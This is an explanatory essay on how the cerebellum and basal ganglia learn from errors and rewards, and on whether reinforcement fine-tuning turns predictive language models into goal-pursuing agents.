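# Which brain systems produce goal pursuit, and whether reinforcement fine-tuning adds them to predictive language models

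## Predicting, pursuing a goal, and the argument from the brain

Prediction and goal pursuit are different abilities. A predictor estimates what is true or what will happen next. A system that pursues a goal acts to bring about an outcome, and often tries another way when the first attempt fails. A program that forecasts rain only predicts, and making it more accurate would not give it any tendency to change the weather. Animals do both, and neuroscientists have long drawn a roughly similar contrast between the cerebellum, which learns to predict by correcting errors, and the basal ganglia, which learn from reward.

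Some writers on artificial intelligence apply this kind of contrast to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and many then train it further by rewarding good answers. If a system can predict well without pursuing goals, what would make it pursue them, and does training with rewards do this?

People disagree about whether prediction is a goal. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton, a founder of the theory of learning from reward, disagreed: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." According to the forum post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, agents differ from pure predictors in that they do things they don't value in themselves because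 those things lead to something else. A pure predictor gains nothing from steps that reach beyond its current prediction.

Both remarks rely on a distinction between describing the world and evaluating it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that in standard theories, one component represents the state of the world and another assigns reward to it. The paper also explores an alternative in which both description and evaluation arise together from an agent's goal. If that is right, adding goals to an existing predictor may be a poor description of how purposeful behaviour develops.

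### The signals that drive learning

Suppose someone reaches for a cup and misses. In supervised learning, the signal has the form "too far left by 3 cm", from which the learner can work out what the output should have been. In reinforcement learning (RL), the signal is just "bad", with no indication of whether the hand went left or right, so the learner has to vary its reaches and repeat whatever scored better than expected.

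Self-supervised learning also works from detailed errors, but the data supply the right answer, so no teacher has to label it. For example, the learner predicts where the hand will appear, and the error is the difference between the predicted and actual positions. For the argument below, self-supervised learning counts as supervised learning because the signal still specifies the correct output.

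The mathematics shows the contrast in one line each. Take a single connection in a network, with a strength (a "weight") that learning adjusts. In simplified form, the rules that Doya (1999) gives in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* are:

- Supervised: change in weight = k × (target − output) × input
- Reinforcement: change in weight = k × δ × (action taken − average action) × input

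Here k sets the speed of learning, and δ is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. Value means the total future reward expected from a situation. The full formula also discounts later rewards. In the supervised rule each output has its own error, while in the reinforcement rule all outputs share the same δ. If the hand happened to veer right of its average path, a positive δ makes veering right more likely next time, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

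People can learn to correct a reach either by seeing their errors or by being rewarded for hitting the target. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, hid people's hands under a screen and gradually rotated the cursor that represented the hand, by up to 8 degrees. One group saw the cursor throughout. Another saw no cursor and learned only whether each reach had hit the target. Both groups corrected their reaches by almost the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor and 7.49 without. When then asked to point to where their unseen hand had just been, people who had seen the cursor misjudged the hand's position by about 9 degrees, while those who had learned from hits and misses showed no significant change. So both signals changed the movement, but only the visible error detectably changed people's prediction of what the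 movement would lead to.

*Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance between exploration and motor noise* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2015) tested twelve patients with cerebellar degeneration on a similar task. The patients retained nothing of what they had learned from visible errors. When the only feedback was success or failure, they learned less than healthy people of the same age, but they retained all of it after the feedback stopped.

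Their model of the task attributes the shortfall to motor noise. In the model, each reach combines the person's current aim, some deliberate exploration, and motor noise that the person cannot detect. The aim shifts by the exploratory part after a success and stays the same after a failure. Patients explored about as much as controls did, but they had more noise, and people cannot learn to repeat a successful deviation they did not detect. This is good evidence that one form of reward learning can work with a damaged cerebellum, but it comes from reaching in a laboratory, and learning from reward does not by itself amount to pursuing a goal.

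### Doya's division of labour

Neuroscientists traditionally thought of the cerebellum and the basal ganglia as structures for controlling movement. By the late 1990s, too much evidence linked them to other tasks for that view to hold. Doya proposed classifying each structure by how it learns rather than by what it is for. The circuitry within each is strikingly regular, which suggests that each performs one kind of computation with many uses. On this proposal, the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning, and the cerebral cortex in unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in its input without any teaching signal.

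The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. The cerebellum sits beneath it at the back, and the basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep inside, between the cortex and the brain stem. The cerebellum and basal ganglia both receive information from the cortex and send results back to it through a relay called the thalamus, but their teaching signals arrive by separate routes. Climbing fibres reach the cerebellum from the inferior olive, a structure in the brain stem, and fibres that release dopamine reach the basal ganglia from the substantia nigra. Doya, Kimura and Kawato (2001), in *Neural Mechanisms of Learning and Control*, point out that climbing fibres carry the direction and size of an error while the dopamine fibres broadcast a single global quantity, a difference the theory requires.

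Doya restated the proposal in 2000, and it became a standard starting point, though not everyone accepts it unchanged. In *The super-learning hypothesis*, Caligiore, Miall and colleagues (2019) accept that the three systems specialise but object to studying them in isolation. They suggest that when a familiar movement has to adapt to new conditions, reward learning in the basal ganglia may quickly find a rough solution, which the cerebellum then refines.

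Sutton raises a more basic objection in the Patel interview, that animals do no supervised learning, because nobody shows a squirrel examples of the correct action. But Sutton accepts that animals learn to predict, which narrows the dispute a good deal. The cerebellum can learn without a teacher if its error signal comes from comparing its predictions with the sensory input that follows.

Doya's 1999 paper is about how to assemble the modules into "goal-oriented behaving systems", and Doya never claimed that the basal ganglia pursue goals by themselves. The paper describes two ways of choosing an action. In reactive selection, learned values determine the choice directly. In predictive selection, a forward model (a learned predictor of what will follow from an action) predicts the situation a candidate action would lead to, and the value system evaluates that situation, so the predictor is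 part of the system that pursues the goal.

### From brains to language models

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens. In pretraining, it reads existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own outputs. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

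Put next to Doya's scheme, these two stages suggest an argument:

1. The cerebellum is a predictor that learns from errors, and goals survive its loss.
2. The basal ganglia learn from reward, and goal pursuit fails without them.
3. A pretrained language model is, like the cerebellum, a predictor that learned from errors.
4. Reinforcement fine-tuning supplies learning from reward, as in the basal ganglia.
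5. So reinforcement fine-tuning makes the predictor a goal-directed agent.

This argument is a reconstruction of a line of thought, not one author's text. The kinds of learning in the first two steps come from Doya's scheme. The closest published version of the remaining steps is by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues from machine learning and the philosophy of action without relying on claims about the brain. A recent example of the general idea is *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, slides for a 2026 symposium in which Sripada takes reinforcement learning algorithms to be the basis for agency in artificial systems.

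Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares AlexNet, which labels photographs, with DQN, which plays Atari games. AlexNet's training compares each label with the correct one, while DQN's uses only the game score. In an Atari game, a move that earns no points can still be worth making because it leads to points later, and DQN's learning procedure passes credit from the reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible. AlexNet's training doesn't do this, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent only if its outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive to their consequences over a whole episode of interaction.

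A base model is not an agent by that standard. During training, its predictions never change the text it reads next. In use, each token it writes becomes part of its input, but it has not been trained to exploit this.

Whether reinforcement fine-tuning meets the standard depends partly on how one describes the training. The model writes a long answer token by token, each token affects the ones after it, and the score covers the whole answer, which looks like an episode. But one could equally call the whole answer a single action, followed at once by a score and an unrelated new question. That resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents, because their choices never change the situation they face. Training in which a model runs code, reads the result and tries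 again fits the standard much better.

The brain half of the argument also has a gap. Even if goal pursuit fails without the basal ganglia, this would show only that something in them is necessary, whereas the conclusion needs learning from reward to be sufficient, at least once a good predictor is in place. The basal ganglia might also contribute something besides learning, such as the readiness to act at all, and a training method that copied only the learning would leave that out. Reinforcement fine-tuning also typically changes the same weights that pretraining produced, whereas Doya's modules are separate circuits with separate teaching signals.

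A more careful version of the argument would rest on predictive selection. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each thing it might write, evaluates the resulting conversations, and chooses its words accordingly. This is Doya's predictive architecture applied to conversation. The argument would then depend on whether reinforcement fine-tuning builds an evaluator and connects it to the predictions, or only makes some outputs more frequent.

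### What "has a goal" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for at least three things:

- The system behaves as if it had a goal: an observer can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has one.
- It chooses actions for their expected outcome: it does one thing and not another because of what it expects to follow.
- It starts and sustains pursuit unprompted: it takes up a goal without being asked and keeps at it.

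Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a similar separation with a longer list. They treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including goal-directedness, assigning expected values to actions, planning and autonomy. On their view, a system can be strong in one capacity and weak in another.

If behaving as if it had a goal is enough for a system to pursue one, reward may not be needed. A base model that continues the record of a chess game can produce moves that look like attempts to win, because the people who made such moves were trying to win. Butlin discusses a clearer case, a program that learns by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. The two behave alike, but Butlin denies that the copy is an agent because its training was never sensitive to what the moves achieve. Someone who judges agency only by behaviour will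 find that conclusion strange.

Choosing an action for its expected outcome is more demanding, and the argument could fail here even if its first four steps were true. Learning from reward can also produce habits, which are actions that a cue triggers because they were rewarded before, whatever the result is worth now. Psychologists distinguish habits from outcome-driven actions in animals through outcome devaluation, in which they make the outcome worthless and see whether the action stops. DQN chooses by stored values and does not work out consequences when it chooses, so it could satisfy Butlin's definition of an agent and still act from habit in the psychologists' sense.

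Unprompted pursuit raises the question of where goals come from. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of present AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and leave the system to form sub-goals and plans. Sutton similarly concedes in the Patel interview that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, but says it is "in some way given that goal".

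According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes groups the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia) into one learning subsystem. A separate, mostly innate "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sets priorities and generates the reward signals. The theory is far from confirmed in its details. If it is roughly right, though, the cerebellum and basal ganglia are two different learners, and goals originate in the steering subsystem.

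The forum post *Steering subsystems*, which defines the term somewhat differently, says that language models lack such a system, as do most reinforcement learning agents. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the scores usually come from outside the model and stop when training ends, whereas an animal's hunger returns every day. A fine-tuned model might therefore be good at choosing actions for their outcomes, yet start no task until someone typed a request.

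## The cerebellum: learning to predict from errors

The argument from the brain begins with the claims that the cerebellum is a predictor that learns from errors and that goals survive its loss. Good evidence supports both, but neither is as simple as the argument requires. Parts of the cerebellum carry signals about reward, and damage to it can change a person's mood and conduct as well as their movements.

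### The circuit

Mossy fibres carry information to the cerebellum from the body and most of the rest of the brain. They excite granule cells, tiny neurons that number about 50 billion in a human, more than all the brain's other neurons together. Each granule cell sends a fibre towards the surface, where it branches and runs parallel to the folds. These parallel fibres pass through the large, flat dendritic trees of the Purkinje cells. About 200,000 of them contact each Purkinje cell, according to *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022).

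Most Purkinje cells fire spontaneously, 40 to 80 times a second. They inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, which carry the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain, so the output rises when Purkinje cells stop firing.

Each Purkinje cell also has a single climbing fibre, which wraps around it, makes many contacts with it, and fires only about once a second. Around 1970 David Marr, Masao Ito and James Albus each proposed that this one powerful input trains the 200,000 weak parallel-fibre inputs. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020) describes how their proposals differed. Marr thought that a climbing-fibre signal strengthens whichever parallel-fibre connections are active at the time. Albus and Ito thought it weakens them, and Ito added that the signal represents an error. In 1982 Ito and colleagues found this weakening, which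 is now called long-term depression. Later experiments showed that the same connections strengthen when parallel fibres fire without the climbing fibre.

Marr and Albus also proposed a reason for the huge number of granule cells, about 200 for every mossy fibre. With so many, the circuit can represent each situation by a small, distinctive set of active cells, so learning about one situation hardly disturbs what the animal has learned about another. Some imaging studies seem to contradict this because they find a large share of granule cells active at once. Kawato and colleagues answer that the cameras are slow. If half the cells light up in one frame at 30 frames a second, as few as 1.5% may be active in any given millisecond.

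### The error-correcting rule

Each connection follows the supervised rule given earlier: change in weight = rate × error × input, where the error is the target minus the output. A connection whose parallel fibre was silent doesn't change, because its input is zero.

Kawato and colleagues show how a Purkinje cell could do this. The climbing fibre's firing rate, minus its resting rate, represents the error. When the fibre fires above its resting rate, the active connections weaken, so the Purkinje cell fires less and the nuclei send out more. When it fires below that rate, the connections strengthen and the nuclei reduce their output. But a fibre with a resting rate of about one impulse a second has very little room to fall, so it can signal errors in one direction much better than in the other.

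Eyeblink conditioning is the standard test case. An experimenter plays a tone and, a fraction of a second later, puffs air at the animal's eye. At first the animal blinks only at the puff. After enough pairings it blinks at the tone, early enough that its eyelid is closed when the puff arrives. Parallel fibres carry information about the tone, and the climbing fibre signals the puff.

Suppose a fully learned response has the value 1, the learning rate is 0.3, and the input is 1 whenever the tone sounds. To keep the signs simple, let the weight stand for how strongly the tone makes the Purkinje cell pause, so the weight rises as the real connections weaken.

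| Trial | Prediction when the tone sounds | Error when the puff arrives | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so learning is fast at first and then levels off. If the puffs stop, the target becomes 0 and the same rule lowers the prediction from 0.66 to 0.46 and then to 0.32.

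The subtraction has a plausible physical basis. *An Associative Memory Trace in the Cerebellar Cortex*, a doctoral thesis (Jirenhed, 2007), describes a loop in which the cerebellar nuclei inhibit the inferior olive, where climbing fibres begin. As the Purkinje cell learns to pause, the nuclei become more active and inhibit the olive more strongly, so an expected puff produces a weaker error signal than an unexpected one.

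Real conditioning fits the rule only roughly. It can take from a few trials to several hundred, and Gallistel and colleagues argue that the smooth learning curve is partly an artefact of averaging across animals, since in most individuals the response appears quite suddenly. The rule also implies that relearning a faded response should take as long as learning it the first time, but animals relearn much faster. Finally, the rule does not represent time, although a blink is useful only at the right moment.

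### Training single Purkinje cells

In a whole animal, a tone and a puff of air excite many parts of the brain, so it is hard to tell where the learning happens. Jirenhed, Bengtsson and Hesslow (2007), in *Acquisition, extinction, and reacquisition of a cerebellar cortical memory trace*, avoided this problem by using decerebrate ferrets, in which surgery had disconnected the forebrain. They replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the mossy fibres and the puff with stimulation of the climbing fibres, and recorded from single Purkinje cells for up to 16 hours.

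Pairing the two stimuli was enough to make the cells gradually fire less in response to mossy-fibre stimulation alone. The learned response faded when the experimenters stopped the pairing and came back quickly when they resumed it, so the fast relearning seen in whole animals also appears in individual Purkinje cells.

The cells also learned the timing. Gallistel and colleagues reanalysed recordings in which the interval between the two stimuli ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and found that the pause began and ended later when the trained interval was longer. In some cells the mossy-fibre stimulation continued well past the climbing-fibre signal, so the end of that stimulation couldn't have served as the cue. A single volley of impulses was enough to trigger the whole timed pause.

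The usual explanation of this timing is that different granule cells become active at different moments after the tone, and the Purkinje cell weakens its connections to those active at the right moment. Johansson and colleagues tested this in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014) by stimulating the parallel fibres directly, which bypasses the granule cells, and by blocking the neighbouring inhibitory cells with a drug. The Purkinje cells still learned when to pause, so something inside the cell apparently measures the delay. The review *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that Purkinje cells fired least about 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due, whatever the interval.

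That is a problem for the idea that the memory consists only of weaker connections. The ferret study *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning* reports none of the expected long-term depression. Kawato and colleagues, however, describe a consensus that changes in these connections are necessary for several kinds of motor learning. Mice with a mutation meant to abolish long-term depression learned normally, but another group found that the same mice do show it under some conditions, which weakens the evidence against that consensus. The error-correcting rule therefore describes a Purkinje cell's learned behavior better than the changes inside the cell. The ferret results still support the first claim in the argument, because the cells learned from a specific teaching signal without reward or a working forebrain.

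### Why fast movement needs prediction

Signals from the eye take about 50 milliseconds to reach the first visual area of the cortex and about 100 to reach higher ones. A hand moving at two metres a second covers 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. If the brain guided the hand by sight alone, it would correct for where the hand used to be. It would push for too long, see the overshoot late and push back for too long, so the hand would swing back and forth around the target.

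A forward model lets the brain correct a movement using a prediction, without waiting for sensory feedback. When the motor cortex sends a command to the muscles, a copy goes to the cerebellum, which predicts where the hand will be and what sensory feedback will follow. The difference between the predicted and actual feedback is the error that trains the model.

Engineers combine predictions with late or noisy measurements in much the same way, using a method called the Kalman filter:

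estimate = prediction + K × (observation − predicted observation)

K is small when the senses are unreliable and larger when the prediction is unreliable. Recordings from a monkey moving its wrist to follow a target fit this scheme fairly well. The activity of Purkinje cells resembled the prediction step, and the activity of cells in the cerebellar nuclei resembled the correction step. The cerebellum's output at one moment also predicted its input a little later.

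The cerebellum probably does more than learn forward models. An inverse model works in the other direction, from a desired movement to the command that would produce it. Kawato and colleagues think that the cerebellum learns both, and find the evidence for inverse models easier to interpret, especially in eye movements. Two monkey studies designed to distinguish forward from inverse models reached opposite conclusions, possibly because one used slower movements that didn't need an inverse model. When marmosets make quick eye movements, their Purkinje cells as a group seem to send something closer to a command to brake, which depends on predicting when the eye will reach the target.

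The cerebellum does more than predict what will happen, since some of its output drives muscles directly. But an inverse model needs a desired movement as its input, and in these accounts that movement is specified elsewhere in the brain.

### Byrnes's accelerator

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose division between learning and steering came up earlier, gives a simpler account in the forum post *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (2020). Byrnes asks why the brain would train a circuit to produce a signal that it already has. For example, when the eye detects a puff of air, the brain already knows to blink. The main answer is that the correct signal arrives too late to be of much use, so the circuit learns to produce it earlier.

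On this view, the cerebellum monitors a signal somewhere in the brain, learns which patterns tend to come just before it, and learns to send the same signal slightly sooner. If the cortex is about to signal a muscle to contract, the cerebellum detects the pattern and sends the signal first. The cortex's own signal arrives a moment later and serves as the correction. Byrnes calls this an accelerator. *What is the Cerebellum doing?*, a shorter statement of the proposal, puts the number of signals handled this way at about 300,000 and says that the proposal seems to be neither a forward nor an inverse model in the usual sense.

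The idea explains why the cerebellum could help with thought and emotion as well as movement, since a circuit that speeds up signals needn't depend on what they are for. It also explains why people without a cerebellum are slow and clumsy but not paralysed. Its weak point is that when a signal depends on the results of earlier signals, sending it too early could make the feedback loop unstable. When a reader raised this in the discussion of *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*, the reply relied on an assumption that the cerebellum always looks ahead by less than the delay in the loop. Byrnes describes the original post as an attempt to piece things together, and it offers no experiment that would distinguish an accelerator from a forward model. If the idea is right, though, the cerebellum adds no goals and only speeds up what the rest of the brain is already doing.

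### What people lose without a cerebellum

A few people are born with no cerebellum. Constantin's essay *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* draws on published cases to describe them. They are slow to learn to move and speak as children, and they have wobbly limbs, unusual pronunciation, and mild to moderate intellectual disability, but many lived independently and held jobs. Similarly, a dogfish without its cerebellum can still swim, but it misjudges its turns and bumps into the sides of the tank.

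Damage later in life has more specific effects. Gordon Holmes examined soldiers with gunshot wounds to the cerebellum during the First World War and noticed that their worst errors came towards the end of a movement. They started reaching fairly normally, but the arm often failed to slow down before it got to the object, or went past it. Neurologists call this misjudgement of distance dysmetria, and it is roughly what one would expect if someone were guiding the arm by delayed feedback. One patient told Holmes, "I have to think out each movement of the right (affected) arm", while his other arm moved without thought.

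Cerebellar damage also impairs eyeblink conditioning. Every variant of the procedure needs a working cerebellum, according to the review *The little brain and the seahorse*. Constantin says that people with cerebellar damage cannot learn the response, but *Cerebellar tDCS Effects on Conditioned Eyeblinks* describes their learning as significantly reduced. The weaker claim is probably safer for patients in general, because many have lost only part of the cerebellum.

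Researchers took longer to accept the psychological effects. Damage to the rear part of the cerebellum can cause what the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann calls the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Patients have trouble planning, solving spatial problems and shifting their attention between tasks. They usually keep their grammar, but may join clauses that don't belong together, as in one of Constantin's examples: "It's a big job, but it's not easy." Schmahmann theorizes that the cerebellum adjusts thoughts as it adjusts movements, so damage produces a "dysmetria of thought", in which the person can still think but misjudges what fits the situation. In monkeys, damage to one part of the cerebellar nuclei impaired working memory and rule switching but not manual dexterity, which suggests that the problems with thought are not just a side effect of clumsiness.

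Cerebellar damage usually causes no dramatic change in motivation. A patient who overshoots a glass was trying to pick it up, and usually tries again. But the syndrome that Schmahmann and Sherman described in 1998 includes flattened emotion and disinhibited or inappropriate behaviour, and clinicians have also reported apathy in some patients with cerebellar disease. It is hard to know how much the cerebellum itself contributes to these changes, because disease often affects other parts of the brain too, and people with a disabling illness may become depressed. Cases of people born without a cerebellum may instead understate its role, because a brain that develops without one has years to compensate. People can therefore still choose and pursue goals after losing the cerebellum, but their drive and self-control may be affected.

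### Reward signals in the cerebellum

The most serious challenge to the other claim, that the cerebellum learns from errors, came when researchers began recording from the cerebellum in animals working for rewards. Kawato and colleagues list several studies from 2017 onwards that found reward-related signals there. Wagner and colleagues (2017) found them in the granule cells and their parallel fibres. Heffley and colleagues (2018) and Kostadinov and colleagues (2019) found them in the climbing fibres, which were thought to carry error signals.

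In these experiments, some climbing fibres respond when an untrained animal receives an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, these fibres respond to the cue and much less to the reward. This resembles the activity of dopamine cells, which signal a reward prediction error. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a 2026 review of timing in the cerebellum, includes expected reward size among the signals climbing fibres carry.

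Climbing fibres only partly resemble dopamine cells. Dopamine cells fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. In several studies, climbing fibres fired more in both cases, which would signal that an outcome was unexpected but not whether it was good. In another study, which recorded about 6,000 Purkinje cells, mice had to lick after one sound and hold back after another. Their climbing fibres fired less after better-than-expected outcomes and more after worse ones, the reverse of dopamine cells. The results may differ because different patches of the cerebellum use different codes, or because the studies used different tasks.

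A response that moves from an event to its cue does not prove reward learning. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Many parts of the brain are involved in prediction* explains how the same shift can happen with an unpleasant event. If a tone predicts a light, and the light predicts a puff of air, cells in the inferior olive would come to respond to the tone. The method, temporal difference learning, adjusts each prediction to agree with the next one, and it works for puffs of air as well as for rewards such as juice. It learns value only if it is predicting reward. A circuit that predicts whatever is about to happen to an animal would have to predict rewards too.

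Teaching signals also differ in which cells receive them. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes the classical teaching signal as a yes-or-no signal of whether the outcome matched expectations, much like a reward signal. But in the part of the cerebellum that steadies the eyes, separate zones receive climbing-fibre signals for horizontal, vertical and rotational slips of the image, so even a yes-or-no signal in the horizontal zone specifies what to correct. Dopamine cells broadcast much the same signal to a large population of cells. A climbing fibre that carries reward information to one small zone is somewhere between these two cases, so neither "supervised" nor "reinforcement" describes it well.

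The evidence that the cerebellum does reinforcement learning is still inconclusive. Experiments would need to show that its reward signals change its output, and that this change makes the animal choose better-rewarded actions. Some studies find that people with cerebellar damage learn less well from reward, and others do not. Noisy movements may explain some of the deficits, as in the model by Therrien and colleagues.

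The cerebellum and basal ganglia are no longer seen as separate systems. In monkeys, the cerebellum sends signals to the striatum through the thalamus, and part of the basal ganglia sends signals back. In mice, the cerebellum also connects directly to dopamine cells in the midbrain, and Carta and colleagues (2019) linked this pathway to social behaviour. Brain imaging suggests that people have a similar connection, though nobody has traced it cell by cell in primates. The cerebellum may influence what an animal finds rewarding, or how strongly it responds to reward, even if its own learning is mostly error correction. This could help explain why some patients' moods and drives change.

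### The objection from Kawato and colleagues

Kawato and colleagues reject Doya's division of labour at a more basic level. In their view, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and the cortex all have the same purpose, which is reinforcement learning, or selecting the behaviour that serves the animal best. They argue partly from evolution, dating the basal ganglia to about 560 million years ago, the cerebellum to 420 million and the mammalian cortex to 250 million. Each addition had to improve an animal that was already choosing actions, so on this account the cerebellum gave an existing reward learner better predictions and control.

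They also argue that error correction alone couldn't solve the cerebellum's problems. By one estimate from learning theory, a small zone with a billion adjustable connections would need 10 billion examples to reduce its error rate to 5%. At 100 examples a second for eight hours a day, that would take more than nine years (the paper's figure of 347 days is too low by a factor of ten). Babies, by contrast, learn to walk after about 3,000 falls. Error correction also needs a source of error signals. Evolution could wire in a signal for an image slipping on the retina, but hardly one for using a screwdriver or speaking French.

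Kawato and colleagues' solution is a hierarchy in which an upper layer learns from reward and chooses among a small number of sub-goals, such as shifting the body's weight forward. Lower layers use forward models to reach each sub-goal, and the output of one zone may supply the error signal for another. Researchers have used versions of this design in simulations and robots, but in most of the successful robots, engineers chose the sub-goals by hand. Kawato and colleagues admit that the hardest part is explaining how a brain would find them.

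Kawato and colleagues disagree with Doya less than it first appears. They agree that the circuit around each Purkinje cell is best suited to supervised learning, and Doya was classifying structures by how they learn. Their argument from evolution is about what the whole animal gains, and by that standard the eye serves reinforcement learning too. Their objection also fits Doya's idea of predictive selection, since on both views the kind of signal that trained a predictor doesn't determine what the predictor does once it is connected to other systems.

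## The basal ganglia and dopamine: learning from reward

The argument from the brain also claims that the basal ganglia learn from reward and that goal pursuit fails without them. The first claim depends on how the basal ganglia circuit works and how the chemical dopamine trains it. For about 25 years most neuroscientists largely agreed on what learning signal dopamine carries, but several groups now dispute that account. The second claim can be tested by studying people and animals with damaged basal ganglia.

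### How the loop selects an action

The cortex sends the striatum signals about the current situation and actions that might suit it. The striatum connects by two routes to the output nuclei of the basal ganglia. Cells in these nuclei fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, so the circuit holds actions back by default.

In the direct pathway, striatal cells inhibit the output nuclei. When the cells for a particular action fire, the output nuclei stop inhibiting the matching part of the thalamus, which can then excite the cortex, and the action goes ahead. Activity in the indirect pathway, which takes a longer route, makes the output nuclei fire more and suppresses the action. The balance between the two pathways determines what the animal does. Doya describes many of these loops running in parallel, each returning to its own area of cortex, which would let the same mechanism select things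 other than movements.

Dopamine changes the balance by adjusting the connections from cortex to striatum. Cells in the direct pathway mostly carry D1 dopamine receptors, and cells in the indirect pathway mostly carry D2 receptors. On the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active connections onto D1 cells and weakens recently active connections onto D2 cells. A dip in dopamine does the reverse. Doya cites experiments that support part of this account. When cortical input reached a striatal cell that was already active, the connection normally weakened, but it strengthened if a burst of dopamine also arrived. Because only recently active connections change, a dopamine signal that reaches millions of cells can still reinforce the specific action that came before it.

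*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two pathways oppose each other. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Silencing D1 cells on one side of the striatum biased the mice toward one port, and silencing D2 cells biased them toward the other.

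According to *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating*, both kinds of cell became active when a learned cue appeared, even though a burst of dopamine should excite D1 cells and quiet D2 cells. "Go" and "stop" are reasonable names for what the pathways do to the output nuclei, but they don't predict well when each pathway will fire.

### The reward prediction error

A signal that just reported reward would be a poor teacher. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, and a reward that the animal fully expected gives it no reason to change anything. The reward prediction error deals with both problems:

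δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value of the situation an animal is leaving, V(next) is the value of the one it is entering, and r is any reward it receives on the way. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps after r counts as 0.81.

The animal then corrects the value of the situation it has left:

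new V(now) = V(now) + rate × δ

V(next) estimates all the rewards still to come, so the animal can learn at every step without waiting for them to arrive. This is temporal difference learning, the method mentioned earlier for the cerebellum, used here to predict reward.

Suppose a cue comes on, a delay follows, and then the animal gets a reward of 1. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5, and let both values start at 0. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the period before it stays at 0.

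| Trial | δ when the cue appears | δ when the delay begins | δ when the reward arrives | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the reward is completely unexpected, and only the delay gains value. On the second, the start of the delay produces a positive error, so the cue gains value too. By the third trial the cue also produces an error. The errors in each row add up to 1 because learning moves the error earlier without changing the total. After many trials the entire error occurs at the cue, which the animal can't predict. If the reward then doesn't arrive, δ at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

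### Actor and critic

Values alone don't determine what an animal should do. In the actor-critic scheme, a critic learns the values and an actor learns which action to take in each situation. The same δ corrects the critic's value for the last situation and trains the actor through the reinforcement rule given earlier, which makes an action more likely if a positive error followed it.

For example, if a rat presses a lever when the cue comes on in the second trial, δ is 0.5 when the delay begins, and the press becomes more likely even though the rat hasn't received anything yet on that trial. This is how the scheme reinforces an action before its reward arrives.

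Doya reports a proposal that patches of the striatum called striosomes may be the critic, and the surrounding tissue, called the matrix, may be the actor. Striosomes send their output to dopamine cells, and the matrix sends its output to the output nuclei. This wiring fits the proposal but is weak evidence for what each part computes, and later models divide the striatum differently.

The critic stores an estimate of how much reward is likely to follow, and the actor stores tendencies to take particular actions. Neither stores what the reward was, so a system like this can learn to press a lever for juice without representing juice. Like DQN, which plays Atari games, it could therefore act from habit.

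### Recordings and stimulation

Wolfram Schultz spent more than a decade recording from dopamine cells in monkeys. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the recordings closely matched δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded cells fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared, did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. These are the three cases in the worked example. Other groups have since found similar signals in other species and with other methods.

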